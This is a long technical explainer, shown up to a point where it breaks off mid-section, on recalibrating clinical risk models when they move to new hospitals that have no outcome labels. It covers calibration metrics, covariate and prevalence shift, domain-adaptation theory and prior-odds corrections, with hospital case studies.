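# Recalibrating clinical models at new hospitals without outcome labels

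## What goes wrong when a clinical model moves to a new hospital

A clinical risk model is a formula or program that uses a patient's hospital records to calculate a probability, such as the probability that the patient will die before discharge or that a breast lesion is cancer. Its developers fit it to data from past patients whose outcomes they know. The source hospital is the hospital, or group of hospitals, that those patients came from, and the target hospital is one that later adopts the model. A patient's label is the reference outcome, such as death, a biopsy result or a resistant culture.

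A clinical model that predicts risk accurately at the source hospital often gives risks that are too high, too low or too extreme at the target hospital, even where it still ranks sicker patients above healthier ones. Recalibration means changing a trained model's output so that its risks, or the threshold at which it raises an alert, are right for the new population. The usual method compares predictions with local patients' outcomes, but many hospitals do not have those outcomes. Researchers have proposed several ways to manage without them: adjusting to a local disease rate, reweighting the source data, realigning scores, training on features that look alike across hospitals, and training a model on its own predictions. Each depends on an assumption about how the two hospitals differ.

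### Good ranking, wrong risks

Clinicians choose an alert threshold to turn a model's probability into an action. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Among 894 women in a later validation study, that threshold flagged 414 of the 434 with a malignant tumour, a sensitivity of 95%. It left 296 of the 460 women with a benign tumour unflagged, a specificity of 64%.

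Unlike sensitivity and specificity, discrimination does not depend on where the threshold sits. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect; ADNEX reached 0.91. But the AUROC uses only the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if every ADNEX risk were divided by 100, the AUROC would be unchanged and no woman would reach the threshold for surgery.

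Such a division would destroy calibration, which means that, for example, about 20% of patients given a risk of 20% should have the outcome. A hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients shows how a model can discriminate well but be badly calibrated.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Events predicted | Events observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 700 | 28 | 14 | 2% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 20 | 10% |
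| 60% | 100 | 60 | 30 | 30% |

The model's ranking is sound, with an AUROC of 0.79, but every predicted risk is twice the true risk. If the alert threshold is 15%, the model flags 300 patients. Staff who trust its percentages expect one in three alerts to be right, but only one in six is. Two hundred of the flagged patients have a true risk of 10%, which is below the level at which the clinicians wanted an alert.

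Three numbers summarise errors of this kind. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted risk and observed rate, weighted by group size; here it is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.4 percentage points. The other two come from a small regression on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the predicted risk and Y the outcome. The calibration slope is the fitted b, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1, and is ideally 0. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk on average. For the invented hospital, the intercept is about −0.98.

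Miscalibration changes who gets treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a validation of two cardiovascular risk models in two million British patients. The AUROCs were almost equal, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham 206.

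### From one Boston hospital to 205 others

*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) shows how much calibration can worsen at new hospitals, even after careful work at the source hospital. Uddin and colleagues trained models to predict, 48 hours into an intensive-care stay, whether the patient would die before leaving hospital. The training data came from MIMIC-IV, a database of admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They then ran the finished models on 54,696 stays from 205 US hospitals in a second database, eICU. Their main model was a graph neural network, which treats a patient's measurements as linked points. The strongest competing model used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

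The graph network was trained on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors, so its raw risks were far too high. Uddin and colleagues corrected this by recalibrating on labelled Boston patients held out of training. The correction worked in Boston, where across three test sets the slope was 0.90 to 0.98, the intercept lay within 0.05 of zero, and the ECE fell from 0.17–0.19 to 0.010–0.015. In eICU the same recalibrated network had a slope of 0.72. At that slope, two patients with predicted risks of 10% and 50% differ about fivefold in their actual odds of death, although their predicted odds differ ninefold.

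Gradient boosting had a better slope on eICU, at 0.84, but its intercept was −0.40, so it overestimated deaths overall. The graph network was nearly right on average, with an intercept of −0.08. The two models therefore needed different corrections, even though the move and the patients were the same. The change in death rate explains little of gradient boosting's overestimate. The rate was 13.1% in the Boston training data and 11.9% in eICU, a difference that would account for an intercept of only about −0.11 if nothing else had changed.

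Discrimination also fell, from 0.878–0.900 to 0.809 for the graph network and from 0.890–0.909 to 0.819 for gradient boosting, so something else had changed. The eICU hospitals also recorded some tests far less often. Lactate, for instance, was on file for 36% of stays, compared with 68% in Boston. The eICU figures pool 205 hospitals, and results at any one hospital could be better or worse. Uddin and colleagues conclude that a new hospital would have to recalibrate the model locally before using it.

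### Recalibration when outcomes are known

Recalibration is routine when outcome labels are available for local patients, and it is the standard for judging methods that work without them. The simplest version re-estimates only the intercept, adding one constant to every patient's log-odds so that the average predicted risk matches the observed rate. In the invented hospital, this changes predicted risks of 4%, 20% and 60% to about 1.5%, 8.6% and 36%. The predicted total now matches the observed 64 events, but the predicted risk for the highest group is still above its observed 30%.

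Sometimes changing only the intercept can correct a model's predictions at a new hospital. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* tests a score that predicts whether a patient's circulation will return after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. In this Taiwanese city, the calibration slope was 0.90, with a confidence interval that included 1, and the intercept was +0.71. The spread of the predictions was therefore roughly right, but the odds of circulation returning were about twice what the score implied.

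The next version estimates the intercept and slope together. Statisticians call it logistic recalibration, and machine-learning researchers call it Platt scaling. It changes the spread of the predictions as well as shifting them up or down, and in the invented hospital it gives 2.1%, 9.0% and 31%. Both the intercept and the slope have to suit the hospital. *Individual participant data validation of the PICNICC prediction model for febrile neutropenia*, which concerns infection in children with cancer, set the slope separately for each study but used a single intercept from the pooled studies. Predicted infections still came to 1.44 times the observed number, though with a wide confidence interval (0.83 to 2.05).

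Isotonic regression sorts patients by predicted risk and fits the step function that best matches their outcomes, with risk never falling as the prediction rises. It merges neighbouring steps wherever the observed rates are out of order. In the invented hospital it returns the observed 2%, 10% and 30%. Because it doesn't assume a straight line on the log-odds scale, it needs more labelled patients to keep the steps from fitting chance variation in the outcomes.

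None of these versions reverses the original model's ranking of any two patients, so they cannot make a model better at telling patients apart. If the predictors carry different weight at the new hospital, the remedy is to refit the model. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary disease from 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% had it. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck (intercept −1.04) even though the disease was more common there, and its predictions were too extreme (slope 0.63). The researchers re-estimated all its coefficients on Innsbruck patients. An adjustment based only on the two disease rates would have raised the predicted risks further.

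### Why the outcomes are missing

Often the outcome has not happened yet, or nobody has confirmed it. In breast screening, for example, there is no biopsy-proven diagnosis when the software reads the mammogram, and hospitals usually cannot link later results to the images in near real time (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023, *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*). Labels for a model that predicts five-year recurrence take five years to collect. Other labels need an expert to read the chart. For models that work on clinical notes, new labels usually require a rare combination of linguistic and medical knowledge (Laparra, Bethard and Miller, 2020, *Rethinking domain adaptation for machine learning over clinical language*).

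Outcome labels can also be missing for administrative reasons. If a patient dies at home after discharge, the death may be recorded in a registry that the hospital cannot query, or a pathology result may be in another institution's system. A newly opened service has no past patients to learn from.

Even the labels that exist can be misleading. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a collection of biopsied lesions does not represent skin lesions in general (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019, *Causality matters in medical imaging*). Labels known only for patients whom clinicians chose to test, treat or follow up are called selective labels. Once a model is in use, its advice may also change the outcome, which *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) singles out as a difficulty in clinical settings. If an alert leads to treatment and the patient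 survives, the record shows a survivor with a high predicted risk.

### What a hospital may have instead

A hospital without outcome labels usually has some other data. At best, it has all the model's inputs for thousands of patients. If the model runs inside a vendor's product, the hospital may see only the scores. Or it may know a single figure, such as last year's in-hospital death rate.

Recalibration also depends on what the source hospital will share. Laparra and colleagues distinguish sources that share labelled records, sources that share only labelled features extracted from the records, and sources that share only the trained model. The target hospital can also send the source a statistical model of its own data. Laparra and colleagues regard the model-only setting as the realistic one for clinical text, because privacy rules and data-use agreements prevent most records from being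 shared. Most research had studied other settings. Of more than 60 papers on domain adaptation that they found in leading language-processing venues over three years, 15 dealt with clinical text and one mentioned restrictions on sharing. Their count dates from 2020 and covers only language processing, but the same restrictions apply just as much to scans and laboratory results.

What the two sides hold decides which repairs a hospital can even attempt:

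| Target hospital has | Source hospital supplies | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A local outcome rate | The model and the source outcome rate | Adjust all risks to the local rate |
| Scores for local patients | The model and its scores on source patients | Estimate the local rate; realign scores or threshold |
| Full unlabelled records | The model only | Self-training; updates at the time of use |
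| Full unlabelled records | Labelled records or features | Reweight the source data; train aligned features |

### Four ways in which hospitals differ

Whether a repair is correct depends on what has changed between the hospitals. X denotes a patient's recorded features and Y the outcome. P(X) is the mix of patients, P(Y) is the outcome rate, P(Y|X) is the risk for a patient with given features, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of features among patients with the outcome and among those without it. Kouw and Loog (2018) explain in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* that the joint distribution of features and outcomes can be factored as P(Y|X)·P(X) or P(X|Y)·P(Y), and that the simplest shifts change one factor and leave the other unchanged.

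Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A specialist cardiac hospital sees more patients with several risk factors than a general practice does, but two patients with identical risk factors run the same risk in either place. Under prevalence shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Heart attacks are more common among patients whom doctors have already referred to an acute cardiac centre than among people who bring their chest pain to a general practitioner, while a heart attack produces the same symptoms and tracings in both. (Other authors call this label shift or prior-probability shift.)

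Both examples follow van Amsterdam (2024), who points out in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that calibration depends on P(Y|X), so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated under covariate shift, though its AUROC may change. Discrimination depends on P(X|Y), so under prevalence shift the AUROC stays the same but calibration gets worse. Van Amsterdam expects the first pattern mostly in prognosis, where the features help cause the outcome, and the second mostly in diagnosis, where the disease causes the findings. In published validations of cardiovascular models, discrimination did vary more for prognostic models, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic ones. Calibration and discrimination both got worse in the move from Boston to eICU, so neither shift alone is a likely explanation.

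Acquisition shift is a change in how patients are measured while the patients themselves stay the same. The same breast imaged on another manufacturer's scanner yields different pixels, so P(X|Y) changes. Castro and colleagues add a variable Z for the patient's true anatomy and describe acquisition shift as a change in P(X|Z). Roschewitz and colleagues found that a new scanner could move a cancer model's scores enough to disrupt the balance of sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold, even though the AUROC remained stable. Some papers classify acquisition shift as covariate shift, which can cause problems because the same recorded value may now carry a different risk.

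In conditional shift, P(Y|X) changes. One hospital may treat sepsis earlier, so that patients with the same recorded features die less often. The definition of the outcome may also differ. Kouw and Loog give the example of a flu model built to predict "complications" and then used where the word covers more conditions. Prevalence shift also changes P(Y|X), but by the same constant in log-odds for every patient. Conditional shift can change it by different amounts for different patients. Kouw and Loog, who call it concept shift, state that adapting to it is impossible without labelled target data.

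Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a correction designed for prevalence shift may drastically worsen calibration when the images have changed instead. Both shifts can change the model's scores in similar ways, and the hospital may have only those scores to tell them apart.

### Adapting afterwards and preparing in advance

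Transfer learning, as Kouw and Loog use the term, means applying what a model has learned in one setting to another, where even the kind of input or the set of outcomes may differ. Domain adaptation is the narrower case in which inputs and outcomes keep the same form and only their distributions change. It is unsupervised when the source data have labels and the target data do not. Most of the repairs in the table above that use local patient data fall into this category, including some that change only the final scores and some that retrain the whole model. Missing labels make it harder to choose a model as well as to train one. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* that a hospital that has produced several adapted models cannot test them directly to see which one to use.

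Training for robustness happens before anyone has seen the target hospital's data. Developers may pool patients from many hospitals, or vary the brightness and noise of training images so that the model learns to ignore such differences. In the Boston study, for example, an earlier version of the graph network could distinguish a heart rate from an oxygen saturation only by the range of the values. Uddin and colleagues gave each variable its own identity and scaling, and the AUROC in eICU rose from 0.699 to 0.809 without any eICU records being used in training. The slope of 0.72 is for this improved version.

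## Why unlabelled patient records do not determine the right correction

With enough unlabelled records, a target hospital can describe its patients precisely, including how many are over 80 and how many have a raised troponin. But the records do not determine those patients' risks, because many different sets of risks fit the same data. This problem arises even in a model with a single yes-or-no test.

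### Three answers from the same records

At the source hospital, 20% of patients test positive. Patients who test positive have a 40% risk of the outcome and those who test negative have a 5% risk, so 12% of all patients have the outcome (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%). At the target hospital, 40% of patients test positive, and their outcomes and those of the other patients are unknown.

Under covariate shift, the target hospital has more high-risk patients, but the risks within the two groups stay at 40% and 5%, so the model needs no correction.

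Under prevalence shift, the outcome itself has become more common, and the test behaves as before in patients with the outcome and in patients without it. At the source, 8 of every 12 patients with the outcome tested positive (66.7%), and so did 12 of every 88 patients without it (13.6%). If π is the outcome rate at the target hospital, then

0.667π + 0.136(1 − π) = 0.40

which gives π = 49.7%. By Bayes' rule, the risk for a positive patient is 0.667 × 0.497 / 0.40, or about 83%. For a negative patient it is about 28%.

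Alternatively, the patients may be just like those at the source, but the target hospital uses a new assay that gives a positive result to a random quarter of the patients who would have tested negative on the old one. That also raises the share of positives from 20% to 40%. Half of these positives would have been positive on the old assay and have a risk of 40%; the other half would have been negative and have a risk of 5%. The average risk among positives is therefore 22.5%, while the risk among negatives stays at 5%.

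| What changed | Risk if positive | Risk if negative | Outcomes per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients (covariate shift) | 40% | 5% | 190 |
| Outcome rate (prevalence shift) | 83% | 28% | 497 |
| Assay (acquisition shift) | 22.5% | 5% | 120 |

If clinicians treat everyone with a risk above 25%, they should treat 400 of every 1,000 patients in the first case, all 1,000 in the second and nobody in the third. More unlabelled records would only confirm that 40% of patients test positive.

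The same holds for any model. Unlabelled records reveal only P(X), and they would look the same under any P(Y|X), with any risk from 0 to 100% for each kind of patient. Recording more features doesn't help, because adding a second yes-or-no test turns two unknown risks into four. Knowing the local outcome rate narrows the possibilities but still leaves more than one. A rate of 19% would rule out the second and third answers above, but it fits risks of 25% and 15% just as well as 40% and 5%.

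### A bound with one term nobody can measure

Theorists have asked a more modest question: how badly can a source model do at the target hospital? The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns models that classify each patient as yes or no, and error means the share of patients whom a model classifies wrongly. Let H be the set of models that the developers are willing to consider, such as all linear rules on certain features. Then for every model h in H,

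target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The developers can estimate the source error from labelled source patients. The distance d compares the two hospitals' unlabelled records. Two models in H may disagree more often at one hospital than at the other, and ½d is the largest such difference over all pairs of models in H. In practice, as Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, estimating d amounts to training a classifier to tell source patients from target patients. The worse that classifier does, the smaller the distance. The last term, λ, is the source error plus the target error of the best joint model, which is the model in H with the lowest sum of the two.

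To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint model. At the target hospital, h can be wrong only about patients on whom h* is wrong or the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½d higher than at the source, where they disagree only about patients on whom at least one of them is wrong. The error of h at the target is therefore at most the sum of h*'s error there, both models' errors at the source, and ½d.

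In the example, H contains four models: flag everyone, flag no one, flag the positives or flag the negatives. Flagging no one has the lowest source error, 12%. The value of ½d is 0.20, because positives make up 20% of patients at one hospital and 40% at the other. Both numbers are the same in all three scenarios, but λ is 0.31 under covariate shift, 0.39 under prevalence shift and 0.24 with the new assay. Calculating λ requires each model's target error, and therefore target labels. Redko and colleagues call this term nonestimable, and most of the bounds in their survey contain a similar term.

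An earlier version of the bound replaces λ with the average difference between the two hospitals' true risks for identical patients. That difference is zero under covariate shift, but the distance in this version counts every difference between the two populations, whether or not it matters to the models in H, and cannot in general be estimated from finite samples.

Even where λ is small, the guarantee is often too loose to use. When the bound is computed from samples instead of whole populations, it gains another term to account for sampling error. For linear rules on nine features, with 10,000 unlabelled records from each hospital and 95% confidence, that term alone is about 0.57. The bound also covers only errors in yes-or-no predictions, so even a small target error would not show that the predicted risks are calibrated.

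The unmeasured term matters for a popular family of repairs that train a model on features that look alike at both hospitals. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, point out that these repairs are usually justified on the grounds that they minimise two of the three terms. The third term can grow while the other two shrink. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes how making the features alike can discard information needed for the target predictions, which adds an error that nobody can observe.

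### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, even under covariate shift, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed unless both the distance d and λ are small. This holds for any number of labelled source records and unlabelled target records. For the case where d is not small and the case where λ is not small, they constructed pairs of hospitals that defeat every algorithm. Whatever the algorithm and the sample sizes, there is some set of target labels for which it has at least a 50% chance of misclassifying at least half of the target patients.

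Their construction for a small distance can be restated with a laboratory value. Suppose the source hospital's analyser reports only odd readings (1, 3, 5 and so on), the target hospital's reports only even ones, and every source patient is healthy. The models are simple cut-offs, and no cut-off separates the two populations by much, so the distance between them is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, but only because no reading occurs at both hospitals, so there are no patients with the same reading whose risk could differ between them. The target hospital's unlabelled records would be the same whether its patients were all healthy or all ill. A classifier that is wrong about 10% of them in one case is wrong about 90% in the other.

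The other theorem uses the same construction, except that all the target patients now fall into a small part of the source population. One model could do well at both hospitals, because mistakes in that part add little to its source error, but the source labels aren't enough to identify it. Ben-David and colleagues also give two examples with the same unlabelled records but reversed target labels. Reweighting the source data to resemble the target brings the error close to zero in one and close to 100% in the other.

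These results are consistent with the three-answer example, where covariate shift gave definite risks of 40% and 5%. In that example the source hospital had plenty of patients with each test result, whereas the theorems rely on poor overlap, with target patients whom the source data do not cover. Having a few such patients at the source would not help much, because a finite sample would usually miss them.

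Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, asked how much data an algorithm needs when the overlap is good. Their conditions are generous:

- Covariate shift holds, and the distance d is zero.
- Every kind of patient is at least half as common at the source as at the target.
- At the target hospital, either everyone has the outcome or no one does, and the algorithm knows this.

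A single labelled target patient would give the answer. Without one, let ε be the error that the hospital will accept and δ the chance of exceeding it, with ε + δ below ½. No algorithm can succeed in every such case if the two samples together contain fewer than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

records, where |X| is the number of distinct kinds of patient. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 25,000 records for 30 yes-or-no features, 812,000 for 40 and 26 million for 50.

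In one hard case, half of the possible kinds of patient at the source always have the outcome and half never do, with no pattern to which are which. The target hospital sees only one half. To find out which half, the algorithm needs a target patient who exactly matches a labelled source patient. The square root appears for the same reason that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday.

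Real diseases have patterns, so the theorems do not rule out success in practice. If the distance and λ are both small, a model trained on the source works unchanged at the target, even without covariate shift. When covariate shift does hold, good overlap also helps. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, shows that if every kind of patient is at least C times as common at the source as at the target, the target error is at most the source error divided by C. In the example, C is ½ and flagging no one has a source error of 12%, so under covariate shift its target error is at most 24%. The actual figure in that case is 19%.

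Similar patients often have similar outcomes, so an algorithm can give each target patient the label of the most similar source patient. Ben-David presents a guarantee for this method when few patients lie near the boundary between the two outcomes. But one term in the guarantee shrinks very slowly as the source sample grows. With 20 features, halving it takes about two million times as many source patients. Ben-David and Urner report that in some settings most of the records can be unlabelled target records and the labelled source sample can be of ordinary size, which helps hospitals with large archives.

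These theorems concern worst cases, which may be rare in medicine. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) instead averages over all possible pairs of hospitals, weighted by their probability, and assumes covariate shift throughout. The best possible algorithm then gives each patient the label that is more probable given the samples from both hospitals. If those samples leave odds of nine to one for every target patient, the algorithm mislabels 10% of them on average, and no other algorithm can do better. This average is probably closer than the worst case to what a hospital would experience. But someone must decide in advance how probable each kind of difference between hospitals is, and cannot get those probabilities from the target records.

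### What each assumption settles

An assumption that fixes the part of the distribution the records do not determine gives a single correction. Each such assumption also has some consequences that a hospital can check without outcome labels.

| Assumption | Correction it justifies | What can be tested without outcomes | What the hospital must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, with overlap | Keep the source risk for each kind of patient; reweight the source data if the model fits the new mix poorly | Whether the source has enough patients of every kind seen at the target | Patients with the same features run the same risk |
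| Prevalence shift | Estimate the new outcome rate and multiply every patient's odds by one factor (7.25 in the example) | Whether the target records look like a blend of source patients with and without the outcome | Each of those two groups looks the same at both hospitals |
| Acquisition shift with a known change in measurement | Convert the readings, or average the risk over the readings the old assay might have given | How the two assays differ, by running the same samples on both | The patients and their risks have not changed, and misreadings are unrelated to the outcome |
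| Small distance and small λ | Use the source model, with a limit on its error but no particular set of risks | The distance | λ |

Unlabelled records can rule out an assumption about the shift but can't confirm it. In the example, prevalence shift allows the share of positives to be anywhere from 13.6%, when no target patient has the outcome, to 66.7%, when all of them do. A share of 80% would rule out prevalence shift, but the observed 40% is only compatible with it. The check is stricter with many features, and researchers have used this idea to build tests that try to tell the shifts apart. Even then, a change in how patients are measured may resemble a change in prevalence.

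### Choosing an assumption from causes and effects

The choice of correction therefore has to draw on medical knowledge. Van Amsterdam pairs prognosis with covariate shift and diagnosis with prevalence shift. This pairing rests on the causal principle that how common a cause is and how it produces its effects are separate facts. For example, a town can have more smokers without smoking becoming more dangerous. So when two hospitals differ only in the patients they see, the frequency of the causes should differ but the mechanism should stay the same. This is covariate shift if the features cause the outcome, and prevalence shift if the outcome causes the features.

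Suppose that a positive result in the three-answer example means the patient carries a gene variant that raises the risk of later heart disease. A higher share of carriers at a hospital is no reason to think the variant has become more harmful, so the natural answer is 40% and 5%. If a positive result instead means raised troponin, which heart damage causes, a higher share of positives suggests that more patients are having heart attacks, so the natural answer is 83% and 28%.

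Some predictors are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Van Amsterdam's example is a model that predicts lung cancer from yellow fingers, when smoking causes both. If the target hospital has fewer smokers, P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) both change, so neither the covariate-shift correction nor the label-shift correction is right. Many hospital prognostic models may have this problem. For example, a high lactate and a death in intensive care can both result from how ill the patient was on arrival. We therefore can't assume covariate shift for every prognostic model. The argument also fails under conditional shift, when the mechanism itself differs between the hospitals.

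In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) tested the causal side of the argument in a simulation. They drew a diagram of causes and effects from the medical literature and fitted it to 1,737 participants in a US and Canadian study of Alzheimer's disease. They then used the fitted equations to generate artificial populations of 10,000 people. Some populations were like the original participants, while others had a lower average age, fewer carriers of the APOE ε4 gene variant or a different process setting the level of tau protein. They trained some models on direct causes of impairment, such as age and tau, others on its consequences, such as brain volumes and memory scores, and others on all the variables.

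When the average age fell from about 73 to 35, the typical gap between predicted and observed risk grew by 0.009 for logistic regression on causes, 0.300 for the same method on consequences, and 0.031 with all the predictors. The AUROC showed no consistent pattern. In two of the altered populations, it rose by 0.03 for models that used consequences, so anyone checking only discrimination would have missed the problem.

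Predicting from causes worked well partly because the simulation kept the equation for impairment fixed, and in real hospitals that relationship may differ. One of the fitted equations was also implausible because it made impairment slightly less likely with age. The poor result for predicting from effects was not a case of prevalence shift. The share of people with impairment hardly moved, from 70.0% to 68.3%, while the average score on a 30-point cognitive test rose from 27.3 to 29.6, so scores must have changed among people with the same diagnosis. A correction for prevalence would have lowered everyone's odds by about 8% and left most of the error in place. Predicting from effects is a reason to consider prevalence shift, but that assumption holds only if nothing else that differs between the hospitals also alters those effects.

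Most clinical models use both causes and effects of the disease as predictors. A model for heart attack may use age and smoking, which contribute to the disease, along with chest pain and troponin, which result from it. Such a model stays calibrated if only the recorded causes differ between hospitals. But suppose the disease is also more common at the target hospital for an unrecorded reason, such as diet. Patients there then have a higher risk than patients at the source with the same predictor values, so the covariate shift assumption fails. The prevalence shift assumption also fails if the target hospital serves an older population, because its heart attack patients will tend to be older than those at the source. Neither standard correction handles both shifts together.

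Van Amsterdam suggests that, where possible, developers choose predictors that are all causes or all effects. This restriction can make a model worse at telling patients apart. In the simulation by Fehr and colleagues, models with all the predictors had a higher AUROC than models with only the causes, both in the original population and in every altered one.

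## Adjusting risk estimates to a known local disease rate

A hospital without outcomes for individual patients may still know how common the outcome is. Hospitals count their deaths, and their laboratories compile antibiograms, tables of how often each antibiotic works against local bacteria. If the local rate differs from the source hospital's, a short formula adjusts every patient's risk estimate. This adjustment is exact under prevalence shift, but it can make good predictions worse under other shifts.

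### The prior-odds correction

Bayes' rule splits a patient's odds of the outcome into two factors:

P(Y=1|X) / P(Y=0|X) = [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Here π is the outcome rate, so the last factor is the odds for a patient about whom the hospital knows nothing. The other factor, the likelihood ratio, compares how often these features occur in patients with the outcome and in patients without it. Under prevalence shift the likelihood ratio is the same at both hospitals, and only π changes. Dividing the model's odds by the source hospital's π/(1 − π), multiplying by the local one and taking logarithms gives

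logit(new risk) = logit(model risk) − logit(source rate) + logit(local rate)

Suppose the model gives a patient a 20% risk, or odds of 0.25. If the source rate is 10% (odds of 0.111), dividing the patient's odds by the source odds gives a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the local rate is 25% (odds of 0.333), the patient's new odds are 2.25 × 0.333 = 0.75, a risk of 43%.

In this example, the correction triples every patient's odds, which leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. For alerts, it has the same effect as lowering the threshold. With a 15% threshold, the corrected model flags everyone whose original risk was above about 5.6%.

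The source rate in the formula must be the rate built into the model's outputs, which may differ from the source hospital's rate. Uddin and colleagues trained their graph network on balanced data, so its built-in death rate was near 50%. Entering Boston's actual rate of 13.1% as the source rate would have left the network's raw outputs far too high. That figure would have been about right only after recalibration on Boston patients. The formula also does not change the calibration slope, so the network's slope in eICU would have stayed at 0.72 whatever death rate was entered.

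### Antibiotic resistance at four US centres

Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic one to three days before the laboratory can report which drugs will work. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used 7.5 million results from Stanford, East Carolina, UT Southwestern and Mass General Brigham to build models that estimate the chance of resistance from the patient's record. Their web application, a research prototype, lets users enter a local resistance rate and applies the formula above.

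To test the correction, they left out one centre at a time. They trained a model on the other three, recalibrated it on held-out patients from those three, and ran it at the fourth with and without the correction. Across 20 combinations of model and centre, the correction lowered the mean ECE from 0.044 to 0.033, and 15 combinations improved. In the five combinations where the resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points, the mean ECE fell from 0.061 to 0.037, and four improved. These means imply a fall from about 0.038 to 0.032 in the other 15.

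The correction therefore helped most where the rates differed most, as expected. But three-quarters of the average error remained, so most of the miscalibration at an unseen centre had causes other than the difference in rates.

The four academic centres don't differ much in their resistance rates, so Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also created larger differences artificially. They resampled the predictions to vary the share of resistant results, without changing the distribution of scores within the resistant or susceptible group. At a resistance rate of 40%, the correction reduced the median ECE from 0.20 to 0.06. The resampling forces prevalence shift to hold, so this result shows that the formula works under that assumption, but not how often the assumption holds between real hospitals.

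Both tests also took the rate for each left-out centre from the same cultures that the model was predicting, which Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues call an "oracle-prevalence implementation". This gave the correction an advantage, because a real hospital would have only an antibiogram from an earlier period. The researchers recommend that the hospital choose that period in advance, fix the correction before testing it, and then monitor both the level and the slope of calibration.

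### Intensive-care deaths at 185 hospitals

*Prevalence Shift and ICU Mortality Miscalibration Across Institutions* applies the same formula to far more hospitals. The evidence is weaker because it comes from a summary on the author's website, which lists the paper as submitted. The author trained four kinds of model on 45,587 patients in MIMIC-IV, of whom 10.8% died, and tested them on 159,224 patients at 185 eICU hospitals. Death rates at those hospitals ranged from zero to 19.7%, with a mean of 5.2%.

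| Model | Mean ECE before | Mean ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.080 | 0.028 |
| LightGBM (gradient boosting) | 0.085 | 0.037 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.464 | 0.261 |

The paper attributes the random forest's remaining error to overconfidence. Another possible explanation is that the correction used the wrong source rate. For the ECE to reach 0.464 where about 5% of patients die, the average prediction must have been near 50%, which is typical of a model trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors. Entering 10.8% as the source rate for such a model, instead of 50%, would leave an error of about 0.27, close to the 0.261 in the table.

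For the other three models, the correction removed 56% to 65% of the error. The reduction was 24.5% at hospitals whose death rate was within 5 percentage points of the 10.8% training rate, 68.9% for gaps of 5 to 10 points, and 93.5% for larger gaps. The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because no hospital had a death rate above 19.7%, so the hospitals in that group all had death rates below 0.8%. There the formula pushes almost every risk towards zero and almost everyone survives, so the ECE is bound to be small.

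ECE is a lenient measure for this kind of correction. If a hospital predicted the local death rate for every patient, its ECE would be zero, even though the predictions could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The calibration slope would better test whether the individual risks are right.

The summary also compares the correction with ordinary recalibration on 30% of each hospital's labelled patients, which reached an ECE of about 0.022 to 0.024. The author considers the results roughly equivalent and stresses that the correction needs no labels. But the death rate used in the correction seems to have come from all the deaths at each hospital, on average about 45 among 860 patients, while the labelled 30% contained only about 13.

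### Matching the average prediction to the rate

A hospital that holds its own patients' scores can use the local rate in another way. It can re-estimate the intercept much as it would with labelled patients, choosing the constant δ that brings the average predicted risk to the known rate:

average of logit⁻¹(logit(pᵢ) + δ) = local rate

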